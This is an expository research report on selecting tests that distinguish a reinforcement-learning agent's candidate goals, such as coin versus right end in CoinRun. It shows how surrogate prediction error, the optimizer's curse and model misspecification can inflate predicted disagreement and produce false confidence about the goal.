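# Surrogate error in tests chosen to maximize predicted disagreement between an agent's possible goals

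## How are tests chosen to tell an agent's possible goals apart?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reward shapes the policy only through the situations that come up in training. If two goals call for the same actions in all of those situations, training can produce an agent that pursues either one, and the training record won't be enough to tell which. An experimenter can find out by placing the agent in a new situation where the goals call for different actions. To pick that situation, the experimenter has to predict how an agent with each goal would behave there.

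### The coin and the right end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the training levels. When they moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

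In a simplified example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze that has a left end and a right end. During training, a coin always lies at the right end, and the agent learns to go right. It may be seeking the coin or the right end. Both are candidate goals, meaning goals consistent with everything the agent has done.

An agent can have more than two possible goals. A CoinRun level ends in a wall, so Langosco and colleagues also had to consider that their agent might be heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached it, it passed through and kept moving right, which favors "move right" over "move to the wall". The level with the permeable wall was a test, which in this report means a state or environment in which an experimenter places the agent to observe its behavior.

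*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which levels can tell two goals apart. Its example is a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the corner of a maze, so that "go to the corner" can pass for "go to the cheese". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the corner goal is also optimal for the cheese goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy optimal for the corner goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the cheese goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from labels that are always right. The agent may have learned to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and these differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

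Observing the agent on more levels where both goals lead to the same behavior does not help tell the goals apart. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive general bounds on how an agent guided by an internal model of the world may act in new environments. These are the tightest bounds possible from behavioral data alone.

Random tests are not much use either. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions, and it collected the coin in 59 percent of them. A crude policy that always moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.5 percent, because it kept running into the coin on the way. On many such levels, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the right end of the level do much the same thing, so it helps to look for levels where they behave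 differently.

### Why surrogates are needed

An agent with goal g takes action a at test x with probability p(a | x, g). For two possible goals, the true disagreement at x is the distance between their two sets of action probabilities. An experimenter who knew p for both goals could choose the best test, which is the one where the true disagreement is largest.

Nobody can look up p, because the only available agent is the one under study, whose goal is unknown, and there is no second copy with a verified goal. Langosco and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) given a goal. One natural definition is the probability that an agent trained to maximize that goal would produce the trajectory, but they note that this is intractable to compute in practice.

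The experimenter uses a surrogate, a model that predicts how the agent would behave if it pursued a given candidate goal. We write this prediction as q(a | x, g). The experimenter can obtain a surrogate in several ways.

The most direct way to build a surrogate for goal g is to train a new policy and reward it for g. Rewarding a policy for reaching the coin on the original levels does not reliably produce a coin-seeker, since the same training produced the agent that runs right. Some training levels must therefore place the coin elsewhere. In the CoinRun experiments, randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels made a large difference. But the surrogate then has a different training history from the agent it stands for, and may have picked up different habits.

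A second way is imitation. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy per candidate goal on recorded demonstrations, then compares a new trajectory with each policy. Its example is a pedestrian who has two equally quick routes to the grocery and nearly always takes the one through the park. When this person sets off the other way, an observer who has learned the habit can infer that the destination is probably the office, while one who assumes only efficient walking can't tell whether it is the office or the grocery. In grid navigation with systematic habits like this, the imitation-trained policies recognized the goal almost perfectly, while policies trained by reward alone scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. However, the method needs demonstrations from agents known to have each goal, and these are missing for an agent whose goal is in doubt.

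The third way is to use a formula. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) assume a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward that the action leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best action.

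### The procedure

With surrogates in hand, the search for a test runs as follows.

1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability.
2. Train a surrogate for each goal.
3. Generate many possible tests and compute what each surrogate predicts at every one.
4. Score each test by predicted disagreement, that is, by how far apart the predictions for the different goals are.
5. Place the real agent in the test with the highest score and record what it does.
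6. Update the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, and return to step 3 if too much doubt remains.

Steps 3 to 5 take advantage of how little computation a prediction needs. An experimenter can score thousands of tests using predictions, whereas running the real agent may be slow or expensive. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle of choosing a design, running it and updating beliefs as the standard form of adaptive experimentation in statistics.

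Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(g | a) = P(g) × q(a | x, g) ÷ Σ P(h) × q(a | x, h), where the sum runs over all candidate goals h.

Suppose the experimenter puts the coin at the left end. The coin surrogate goes left with probability 0.9 and the right-end surrogate with probability 0.1, and the prior odds are even. If the agent goes left, the probability of the coin goal rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the behavior under one goal divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which turns even odds into nine to one.

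### Two ways to score a test

The simpler score is the difference in predicted action probabilities. With two actions, it is the gap between the two predictions for either action, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With more actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences over all actions. The score ranges from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap).

The other score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal that a test promises. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for an even choice between two outcomes. The formula is

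EIG(x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[q(a | x, g)] over the goals,

with both averages weighted by the current probabilities of the goals. For the coin at the left end, the average prediction for "goes left" is 0.5, and its entropy is 1 bit. Each surrogate's own prediction is a 0.9 to 0.1 split, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The difference is about 0.53 bits, a little over half of the 1 bit that would settle the question.

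The second term removes the noise. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use this score in *Active Inverse Reward Design* to choose questions for the human designer of a reward. They point out that the first term alone favors questions whose answers are merely noisy. Bajgar and colleagues tested a rival score that measured only how unpredictable the agent's actions were. It repeatedly selected a "jail" cell with no exit as the agent's starting point. Every action there is as good as any other, so the agent's actions revealed nothing about its goal.

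A few tests with invented predictions show how the two scores behave at even prior odds.

| Test | Coin surrogate goes left | Right-end surrogate goes left | Difference | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end, as in training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Both ends walled off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Coin at the left end, dead ends on both sides | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 bits |
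| Coin far to the left, right end close by | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.24 bits |
| Coin at the left end, clear paths | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |

The third and fourth tests have the same difference, but the fourth has twice the expected information gain because one surrogate rules out a step left, so seeing the agent step left once would settle which goal it has. Expected information gain also depends on what the experimenter already believes. After one run of the last test, the odds are nine to one in favor of one of the goals, and the expected gain from a second run is only about 0.21 bits, although the difference is still 0.8. Some other criteria weight the difference by the uncertainty of the predictions.

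### Choosing environments to infer a reward

The idea of choosing environments to reveal an agent's goal is about a decade old and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated two reasons why more than one reward function may fit the same behavior. Some reward functions differ only in scale or by a constant, so they lead to the same behavior in every environment and don't need to be told apart. Others differ in substance but fit the behavior seen in the environments tried so far, and testing the agent in new environments can distinguish them. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a few, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

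For an experimenter with a limited choice of environments, they proposed a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could place the walls and the best square was worth 10. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Every method that used observations from only one maze had an error of at least 5.

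In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first posted in 2022), Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the maze where a policy based on current beliefs about the reward would fall furthest short of the best policy for the true reward. They preferred this to an entropy score because some uncertainty about the reward never affects what the agent should do. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues returned to information gain and gave the first guarantees on how many demonstrations such a method needs. On a set of 100 random mazes, their rule reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100.

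### Predictions from stand-ins

All of these methods assume a rule that links goals to behavior. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, the demonstrator follows the same formula that their score uses, so the predictions were guaranteed to have the right form. Their selection rule often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. This makes sense under the formula, because the assumed agent moves at random when nothing it can reach is worth more than anything else, so random movement gives information about the reward. A neural network trained on solvable mazes might do something else when it is walled in. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators that depart from the formula, but with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

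Trained agents do depart from the behavior their assigned goal predicts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to walk to a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. They accept that well-designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under conditions they think language-model agents are unlikely to meet, such as maximizing utility and generalizing perfectly to new environments. Rainforth and colleagues similarly warn that experimental design in general is only as good as the match between the model and the process that generates the data.

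In the notation above, the experimenter wants the test where p differs most between the goals but searches for the test where q differs most. The gap between q and p is surrogate error. Suppose that in some odd maze the surrogates again predict 0.9 and 0.1 for "goes left", while real agents with either goal would go left half the time. The true disagreement is zero, but the score is computed from the surrogates' predictions, so it is still 0.53 bits, the same as for the coin at the left end. A search through thousands of mazes will therefore tend to turn up cases like this, which is an instance of what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

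## Why does maximizing predicted disagreement favor surrogate error?

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest imperfect estimate, that option is worth less than its estimate on average. This effect, which the paper named the optimizer's curse, occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors in each one average out to zero. In a search for revealing tests, the options are the tests and the estimates are the predicted disagreements.

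### Predicted gap, true gap and error

Suppose the agent can go left or right. At some test, an agent seeking the coin would go left with probability p₁ and an agent seeking the right end with probability p₂. The surrogates predict q₁ and q₂, so their errors are e₁ = q₁ − p₁ and e₂ = q₂ − p₂. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The predicted gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two surrogate errors. In the odd maze described above, where real agents with either goal go left half the time, the surrogate errors are 0.4 and −0.4, so the whole predicted gap of 0.8 is error. The search uses only the predicted gap, so it favors a large error as much as a large true gap.

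*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Over many repetitions, the estimate for any one option averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If an experimenter compared three mazes in which both goals lead to the same behavior, with errors like these in the predicted gaps, the largest predicted gap would average 0.85 standard deviations even though the true gap is zero.

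Ben-Haim gives a short proof for the general case. The chosen test has the highest predicted gap, and the best test has the largest true gap. The chosen test's predicted gap is therefore at least as high as the best test's, and its true gap is no larger, so its overestimate is at least as big. Which test is best does not depend on the errors, so the best test's overestimate averages zero, and the chosen test's must average zero or more.

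A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, which makes the top of the ranking even less reliable. If a test's predicted gap is 1, any error must be an overestimate. The calculations below use normal distributions, which have no such limit, so they fit better if the gap is a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p).

### How the overestimate grows with the search

Smith and Winkler's figure rises to 1.54 standard deviations with ten options, and a search for tests may go through thousands. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, work out limits for searches of any size. They study chemists and engineers who let a model score candidate designs because real experiments cost too much. Their errors average zero, have a typical size σ, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The expected overestimate at the winner among N candidates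 is then at most

2σ√(ln N),

however the errors depend on one another. The reason is that the winner's error can't be larger than the largest of all N errors, and the largest of N such draws grows only slowly with N.

They also give a lower bound for when all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. Let z be the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 1/N. The chance that at least one of N errors exceeds zσ is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is always more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The expected overestimate is therefore at least 0.63zσ. For large N, this lower bound grows in proportion to √(ln N), as the upper bound does, so a better proof could improve the upper bound only by a constant factor.

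The table gives both bounds in units of σ, with the actual average for equally good candidates between them.

| Tests searched | Lower bound | Actual average, equal true gaps | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

Searching a million tests instead of a thousand increases the overestimate by about half. Most of the overestimate arises early in the search, so searching somewhat less reduces it only a little. In addition, once a very long search has found tests close to the largest true gap, only error can raise the score further.

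A surrogate that is accurate on average can still select a bad candidate. In one of Ma and Zhao's constructions, half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate scores every candidate correctly except one worthless candidate, which it scores slightly above 1. With 10,000 candidates and an incorrect score of 1.1, the surrogate accounts for 99.95 percent of the variance in true value but still picks the worthless candidate. In another construction, two surrogates have the same mean squared error. One is slightly wrong about every candidate and picks the best one, while the other is wrong about only one candidate and picks it. Ma and Zhao conclude that users should check a surrogate on the candidates it selects.

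### Squared differences are too large before any selection

So far the errors in the signed gap have averaged zero, but a disagreement score usually ignores the sign, since it doesn't matter which of the two agents goes left more often. Dropping the sign introduces a second bias, which is present even when the test is picked at random.

Take the squared difference. Writing d for the true gap,

(q₁ − q₂)² = d² + 2d(e₁ − e₂) + (e₁ − e₂)².

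If both errors average zero, so does the middle term. The last term is a square and can't average zero unless the two errors are always equal. If they are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², it averages σ₁² + σ₂², so

average of (q₁ − q₂)² = d² + σ₁² + σ₂².

Neuroscientists see this bias when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* (2017) explains that the distance between two noisy patterns is larger on average than the distance between the true patterns, because the noise terms are squared and summed.

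Suppose the two goals lead to identical behavior at a test, and each surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true squared difference is zero, but the predicted one averages 0.02, or 0.32 if the standard deviation is 0.4. The bias is largest where the surrogates are least reliable, and it raises those tests in the ranking before the search has selected anything.

Both scores from the previous section have the same bias. The difference in action probabilities uses absolute values, which also turn errors in either direction into disagreement. For expected information gain, suppose agents with either goal go left half the time, but each surrogate independently predicts a probability of 0.4 or 0.6 for going left, with equal chance. The score is 0 bits when the predictions match and 0.029 bits when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average score is about 0.015 bits,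 even though the test can't distinguish the goals.

Neuroscientists remove the bias by measuring the difference twice, on independent data, and multiplying the two results. When the true distance is zero, the products are spread symmetrically around zero, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. An experimenter could do the same with two separately trained surrogates for each goal. This works only if the surrogates' errors are independent, and surrogates trained in similar ways may well make the same mistakes. The optimizer's curse would also remain, because the search would still pick the highest of many noisy products.

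### A few unfamiliar states can dominate the search

So far, the errors have had the same spread at every test. But surrogates, like other trained models, are usually less accurate in states unlike those in their training data. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, the surrogate's error varies most on designs unlike its training data, and the search moves toward those designs.

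Consider a search through 1,000 states, of which 990 are familiar to the surrogates and 10 are not. The signed true gap has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the unfamiliar states are no more revealing than the familiar ones. The surrogate error has a standard deviation of 0.3 in familiar states and 3 in unfamiliar ones. All these quantities are normally distributed and independent.

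Variances of independent quantities add, so the predicted gap has a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 in familiar states and 1 + 9 = 10 in unfamiliar ones. The standard deviations are 1.04 and 3.16. The highest of 990 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, and the highest of 10 averages 1.54. Multiplying each average by its group's standard deviation gives the expected largest predicted gap in that group.

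| | Familiar states | Unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 990 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of true gap | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of predicted gap | 1.04 | 3.16 |
| Expected largest predicted gap | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Expected true gap at that state | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Nearly four out of five such searches select one of the ten unfamiliar states. If the search ranks gaps by absolute value, the share is more than nine in ten.

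The winner of the signed search has an expected true gap of only about 1.1, compared with 3.1 if the experimenter leaves out the ten unfamiliar states. Including those states reduces the expected true gap by almost two thirds, although they make up only 1 percent of the total. The surrogates still look accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and true gaps across all thousand states.

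The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a similar choice among 30 charity programs. Half had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative ones with four times the error, and the true effects had the same spread in both halves. The highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time. Always choosing the program with the highest well-grounded estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the one with the highest estimate overall.

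Accurate surrogates can even make a test less likely to be chosen. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder has a perfect estimate of its value, and the other nine are equally likely to err high or low. The accurate bidder wins only if all nine others err low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Similarly, a test where the surrogates are exactly right will rarely have higher predicted disagreement than all of nine equally revealing tests where the surrogates err.

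Larger searches make this worse. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms that differ in average performance and variability compete to come first. As the number of firms approaches infinity, the firm with the highest variability is likely to win, whatever its average.

### Shrinking the predicted gap

The last row of the table comes from a formula for the true gap to expect behind a given predicted gap. Let τ² be the variance of the true gaps and σ² the variance of the errors. When two quantities are normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the one already known. The predicted gap is the true gap plus an independent error, so its covariance with the true gap is τ², and its own variance is τ² + σ². If true gaps average zero,

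expected true gap = predicted gap × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The multiplier is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between tests. It is 1 ÷ 1.09, or 0.92, in the familiar states and 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, in the unfamiliar ones. The formula still holds for the winning test because the search picked it using only the predicted gaps, which are already in the formula.

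In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same rule for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. Applying the same kind of multiplier to the best-scoring version's measured lead over the average candidate gives its expected true lead.

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by adjusted estimates of this kind. An unfamiliar state would then need a predicted gap of about 31 to match a familiar state with a predicted gap of 3.4. In titotal's simulation, the adjustment removed the average overestimate and reversed the usual choice, so that a well-grounded program came first 90 percent of the time.

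Using the formula requires both variances for each kind of state, and an experimenter rarely knows either. An experimenter can estimate only their sum, from the spread of the predicted gaps. titotal makes the same point about charities, whose true effects nobody observes directly. To measure σ, an experimenter would need the agents that the surrogates stand in for.

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes Tweedie's formula, a correction that does not require τ. Geneticists use it when they pick the strongest of very many measured effects. It corrects each estimate using the slope of the logarithm of the estimates' distribution, which can be calculated from a large set of estimates. However, the formula assumes normal errors of known size, and a search through thousands of tests provides many estimates but not the size of their errors.

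The experimenter may not know which states are unfamiliar. If the 990 and the 10 are mixed together without labels, a high predicted gap is also evidence that the state is one of the unfamiliar ones, and Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Predicted gap | Chance that the state is unfamiliar | Expected true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5 |

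The expected true gap rises with the predicted gap until the predicted gap reaches about 3, then falls. A state with a predicted gap of 5 is a worse choice than one with a predicted gap of 2. Searching for the largest predicted gap therefore selects states beyond the most useful range.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) found the same reversal in simulated competition between firms. Each firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in every round new firms replaced the worst-performing 10 percent. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed. When luck was long-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back toward its starting level of one half, because only extremely lucky firms survived for long.

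The reversal appeared when each firm kept the luck it started with. When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck every round, selection worked well even with long tails. A surrogate's errors persist, because once its training is over, recomputing its prediction for the same test gives the same error.

### Errors that cancel and disagreements that stay hidden

The error in the predicted gap is e₁ − e₂, so any error that both surrogates share equally cancels out. If real agents with the two goals would go left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, and both surrogates overshoot by 0.1, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2. The predicted gap of 0.6 is correct, but the predicted likelihood ratio is 4 when the true ratio is 7.

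Partial overlap helps too. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the variance of the error in the gap is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between the two surrogates' errors is a tenth of what it would be if the errors were independent. Surrogates that share a network design and training levels, and differ only in the goal they trained on, may therefore predict the gap well even if neither predicts the real agent's behavior well. The search undermines this by looking for the tests where the two errors differ most.

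Errors can also be alike across tests. An error that raises the predicted gap equally at every test inflates the winner's score but doesn't affect which test wins, as Hu and Tang point out for their candidates. Similar tests with similar errors are a milder case. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is right on average. A thousand nearly identical mazes therefore count as far fewer than a thousand in the table of bounds.

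Surrogates can also underestimate disagreement, which causes the search to miss good tests. Suppose neither surrogate encountered a closed door in training, and both stand still in front of one. A real agent seeking the coin would open the door, while one seeking the right end would walk past it. The true gap is large, but the predicted gap is zero, so the search never selects this test. Searching longer with the same surrogates doesn't help. The experimenter may notice an overestimated test after running it, if the agent does something that neither surrogate predicted, but can't catch an underestimated test this way because it is never run.

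Ma and Zhao restate a known inequality that covers both kinds of mistake. The selected test's true gap is smaller than the largest available gap by at most the underestimate at the best test plus the overestimate at the selected test. Missing a good test is therefore a small loss if another test is nearly as good and the surrogates predict its gap correctly. The overestimate at the selected test is harder to avoid, because the search favors tests whose gaps are overestimated.

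### When the effect is negligible

The optimizer's curse matters little if errors are small compared with the differences between true gaps. Among the 990 familiar states, the winner's predicted gap exceeds its true gap by only about 0.3, or 8 percent.

The effect is also small when one test is far better than the rest. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. The expected overestimate is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. In the last case, the best option has the highest estimate 98 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation, so the effect fades more slowly than first reported.

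If the errors have the same spread everywhere, the winning test's score is too high, but the choice may still be sound. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the overoptimistic estimate and doesn't mean that the decision was bad. When titotal gave all 30 programs the same spread of error, the top estimate was typically about 25 percent too high. The program with that estimate was still the best one slightly more than half the time, and otherwise it was usually one of the best three. An experimenter in this position can run the winning test and expect less disagreement than the surrogates predict.

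The errors must be small in every group of states that the search can reach, including rare ones. In the example with 1,000 states, the ten unfamiliar states account for half the total squared error and cause nearly all of the harm. If the standard deviation of their error were 1 instead of 3, the search would select one of them only about one time in ten.

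## What can a test chosen this way show about the agent's goal?

If a test has a large surrogate error, the experimenter may learn almost nothing about the goal from it, or may become confident about the goal without good reason. Unfounded confidence is worse than a wasted run because it can lead the experimenter to end the investigation with the wrong answer.

### False verdicts

Suppose the search selects a maze where the coin surrogate goes left with probability 0.95 and the right-end surrogate with probability 0.05. Real agents with either goal would go left with probability 0.9, perhaps because the passage on the right resembles one that led to enemies in training. The agent under study goes left. Applying Bayes' rule with the surrogates' predictions gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, which raises the probability of the coin goal from 50 to 95 percent. But the true likelihood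 ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the move provides no information about the goal.

If the agent goes left three times in a row and the experimenter multiplies the ratios, the odds become 19³, or 6,859 to 1. This treats the three runs as independent evidence. The agent's random choices may well be independent from run to run, but the surrogate error is the same each time. A different maze helps only if the surrogates don't have the same error there.

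An agent seeking the right end would usually go left too, and the experimenter would again calculate odds of 19 to 1 that it seeks the coin. In the one run in ten where the agent goes right, the odds are 19 to 1 that it seeks the right end. So after a single run, the experimenter is always 95 percent sure of one goal or the other, but is correct half the time.

This maze has an expected information gain of 0.71 bits. The earlier maze, with the coin at the left end and clear paths, is a good test, but its expected gain is only 0.53 bits, so the search selects this maze instead.

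Surrogate error can also exaggerate a real difference or reverse it. In each row below, the surrogates predict 0.95 and 0.05, and the agent goes left.

| Case | Real coin-seeker goes left | Real right-end seeker goes left | Computed ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 19 |
| Difference exaggerated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 19 | 2 |
| No difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
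| Difference reversed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 | 1/3 |

Exaggeration does the least harm, because the evidence still favors the correct goal on average. In the last row, the move is evidence for the right end, but the experimenter counts it as strong evidence for the coin.

Selecting tests with large predicted gaps also selects for large likelihood ratios. Predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a ratio of 9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 99. A misleading result from a selected test therefore tends to push the experimenter strongly toward the wrong goal.

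### Wasted tests

Now suppose the agent stands still, which the coin surrogate does with probability 0.02 and the right-end surrogate with probability 0.01. Standing still was unlikely under both surrogates, so both are probably wrong about this maze. Bayes' rule still favors the coin 2 to 1, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and would give the same result if they were 0.8 and 0.4.

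The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the surrogates' probabilities. If the right-end surrogate's probability of standing still were 0.04 instead of 0.01, the odds would be 2 to 1 for the right end. Surrogates rarely take such actions in training, so there is little reason to trust the difference between 0.01 and 0.04.

A single result of 2 to 1 does little harm, since few experimenters would settle the question on those odds. But if the agent stands still in ten runs and the experimenter multiplies the ratios, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the experimenter draws a false conclusion from an uninformative test.

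The experimenter can notice a wasted test because the agent takes an action with an average predicted probability of only 1.5 percent. The false verdict above had no such warning sign, because the agent did exactly what one of the surrogates predicted. A later section covers tests of whether any of the hypotheses fits.

### More runs can make the problem worse

In the odd maze from the first section, the surrogates predict 0.9 and 0.1 for "goes left", but real agents with either goal go left half the time. Repeating the test many times usually doesn't return the odds between the goals to even. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The hypotheses are equally wrong, so the tosses contain no evidence for either. Yet after 1,000 tosses, Bayes' rule gives one of them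 a probability above 99 percent in 73 percent of cases. After a million tosses, it does so in more than 99 percent of cases.

This happens because the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference averages zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and each extra head multiplies the odds by 1.5. In the odd maze, each extra move to the left multiplies the odds by 9, so experimenters become falsely confident much sooner. After 20 runs, half of them would be more than 99 percent sure of one goal, and after 100 runs about three quarters would be.

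Yang and Zhu tried to explain a practical problem in biology. Bayesian analyses of DNA often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 100 percent, but the same data can give a conflicting tree a probability that high when biologists change their assumptions about how DNA evolves.

If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, its probability approaches 1 as data accumulate. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) restates this as a general property of Bayesian comparison among wrong models. In the 0.95 and 0.05 example, the coin surrogate is closer to the true 0.9, so more runs make the coin goal look increasingly certain, but they show only which surrogate better predicts this agent in this maze.

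It can also take many observations for the better of two wrong hypotheses to win. When Yang and Zhu compared hypotheses of 0.42 and 0.6 for the probability of heads on a fair coin, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, received more than 99 percent of the posterior probability in about 15 percent of experiments with 1,000 tosses. Such strong support for the worse hypothesis appeared only when the truth lay between the two. When they compared 0.4 with 0.42, which are both below the true value, the better hypothesis won. A search for maximum predicted disagreement tends to pick tests where the truth lies between the two predictions, because errors in opposite directions widen the predicted gap.

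### Adaptive experiments with a wrong model

Statisticians have studied a related problem in adaptive experiments that estimate a quantity. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) examines experiments in which each measurement is chosen for its expected information gain. It covers the effects of misspecification, when none of the assumed models matches the process that produces the data.

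In their introductory example, the true relationship is y = x², plus noise. One analyst correctly assumes that y is a multiple of x², and another assumes a straight line through the origin. If both measure only part of the range, the first analyst still predicts well everywhere, but the second predicts much worse than with measurements from the whole range.

Choosing measurements to maximize expected information gain creates this kind of lopsided sample. If an analyst assumes that a relationship is a straight line, the line's height is always most uncertain at one end of the range, so the method measures only at the ends. This is the most efficient plan if the relationship really is a straight line.

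Suppose the truth is x² for x between 0 and 100, with negligible noise. A line fitted to measurements at the two ends reaches 5,000 in the middle, where the true value is 2,500. A line fitted to evenly spread measurements reaches about 3,333 there, and its average squared error over the whole range is a sixth as large. The measurements at the ends also fit their line perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from them that the relationship is curved.

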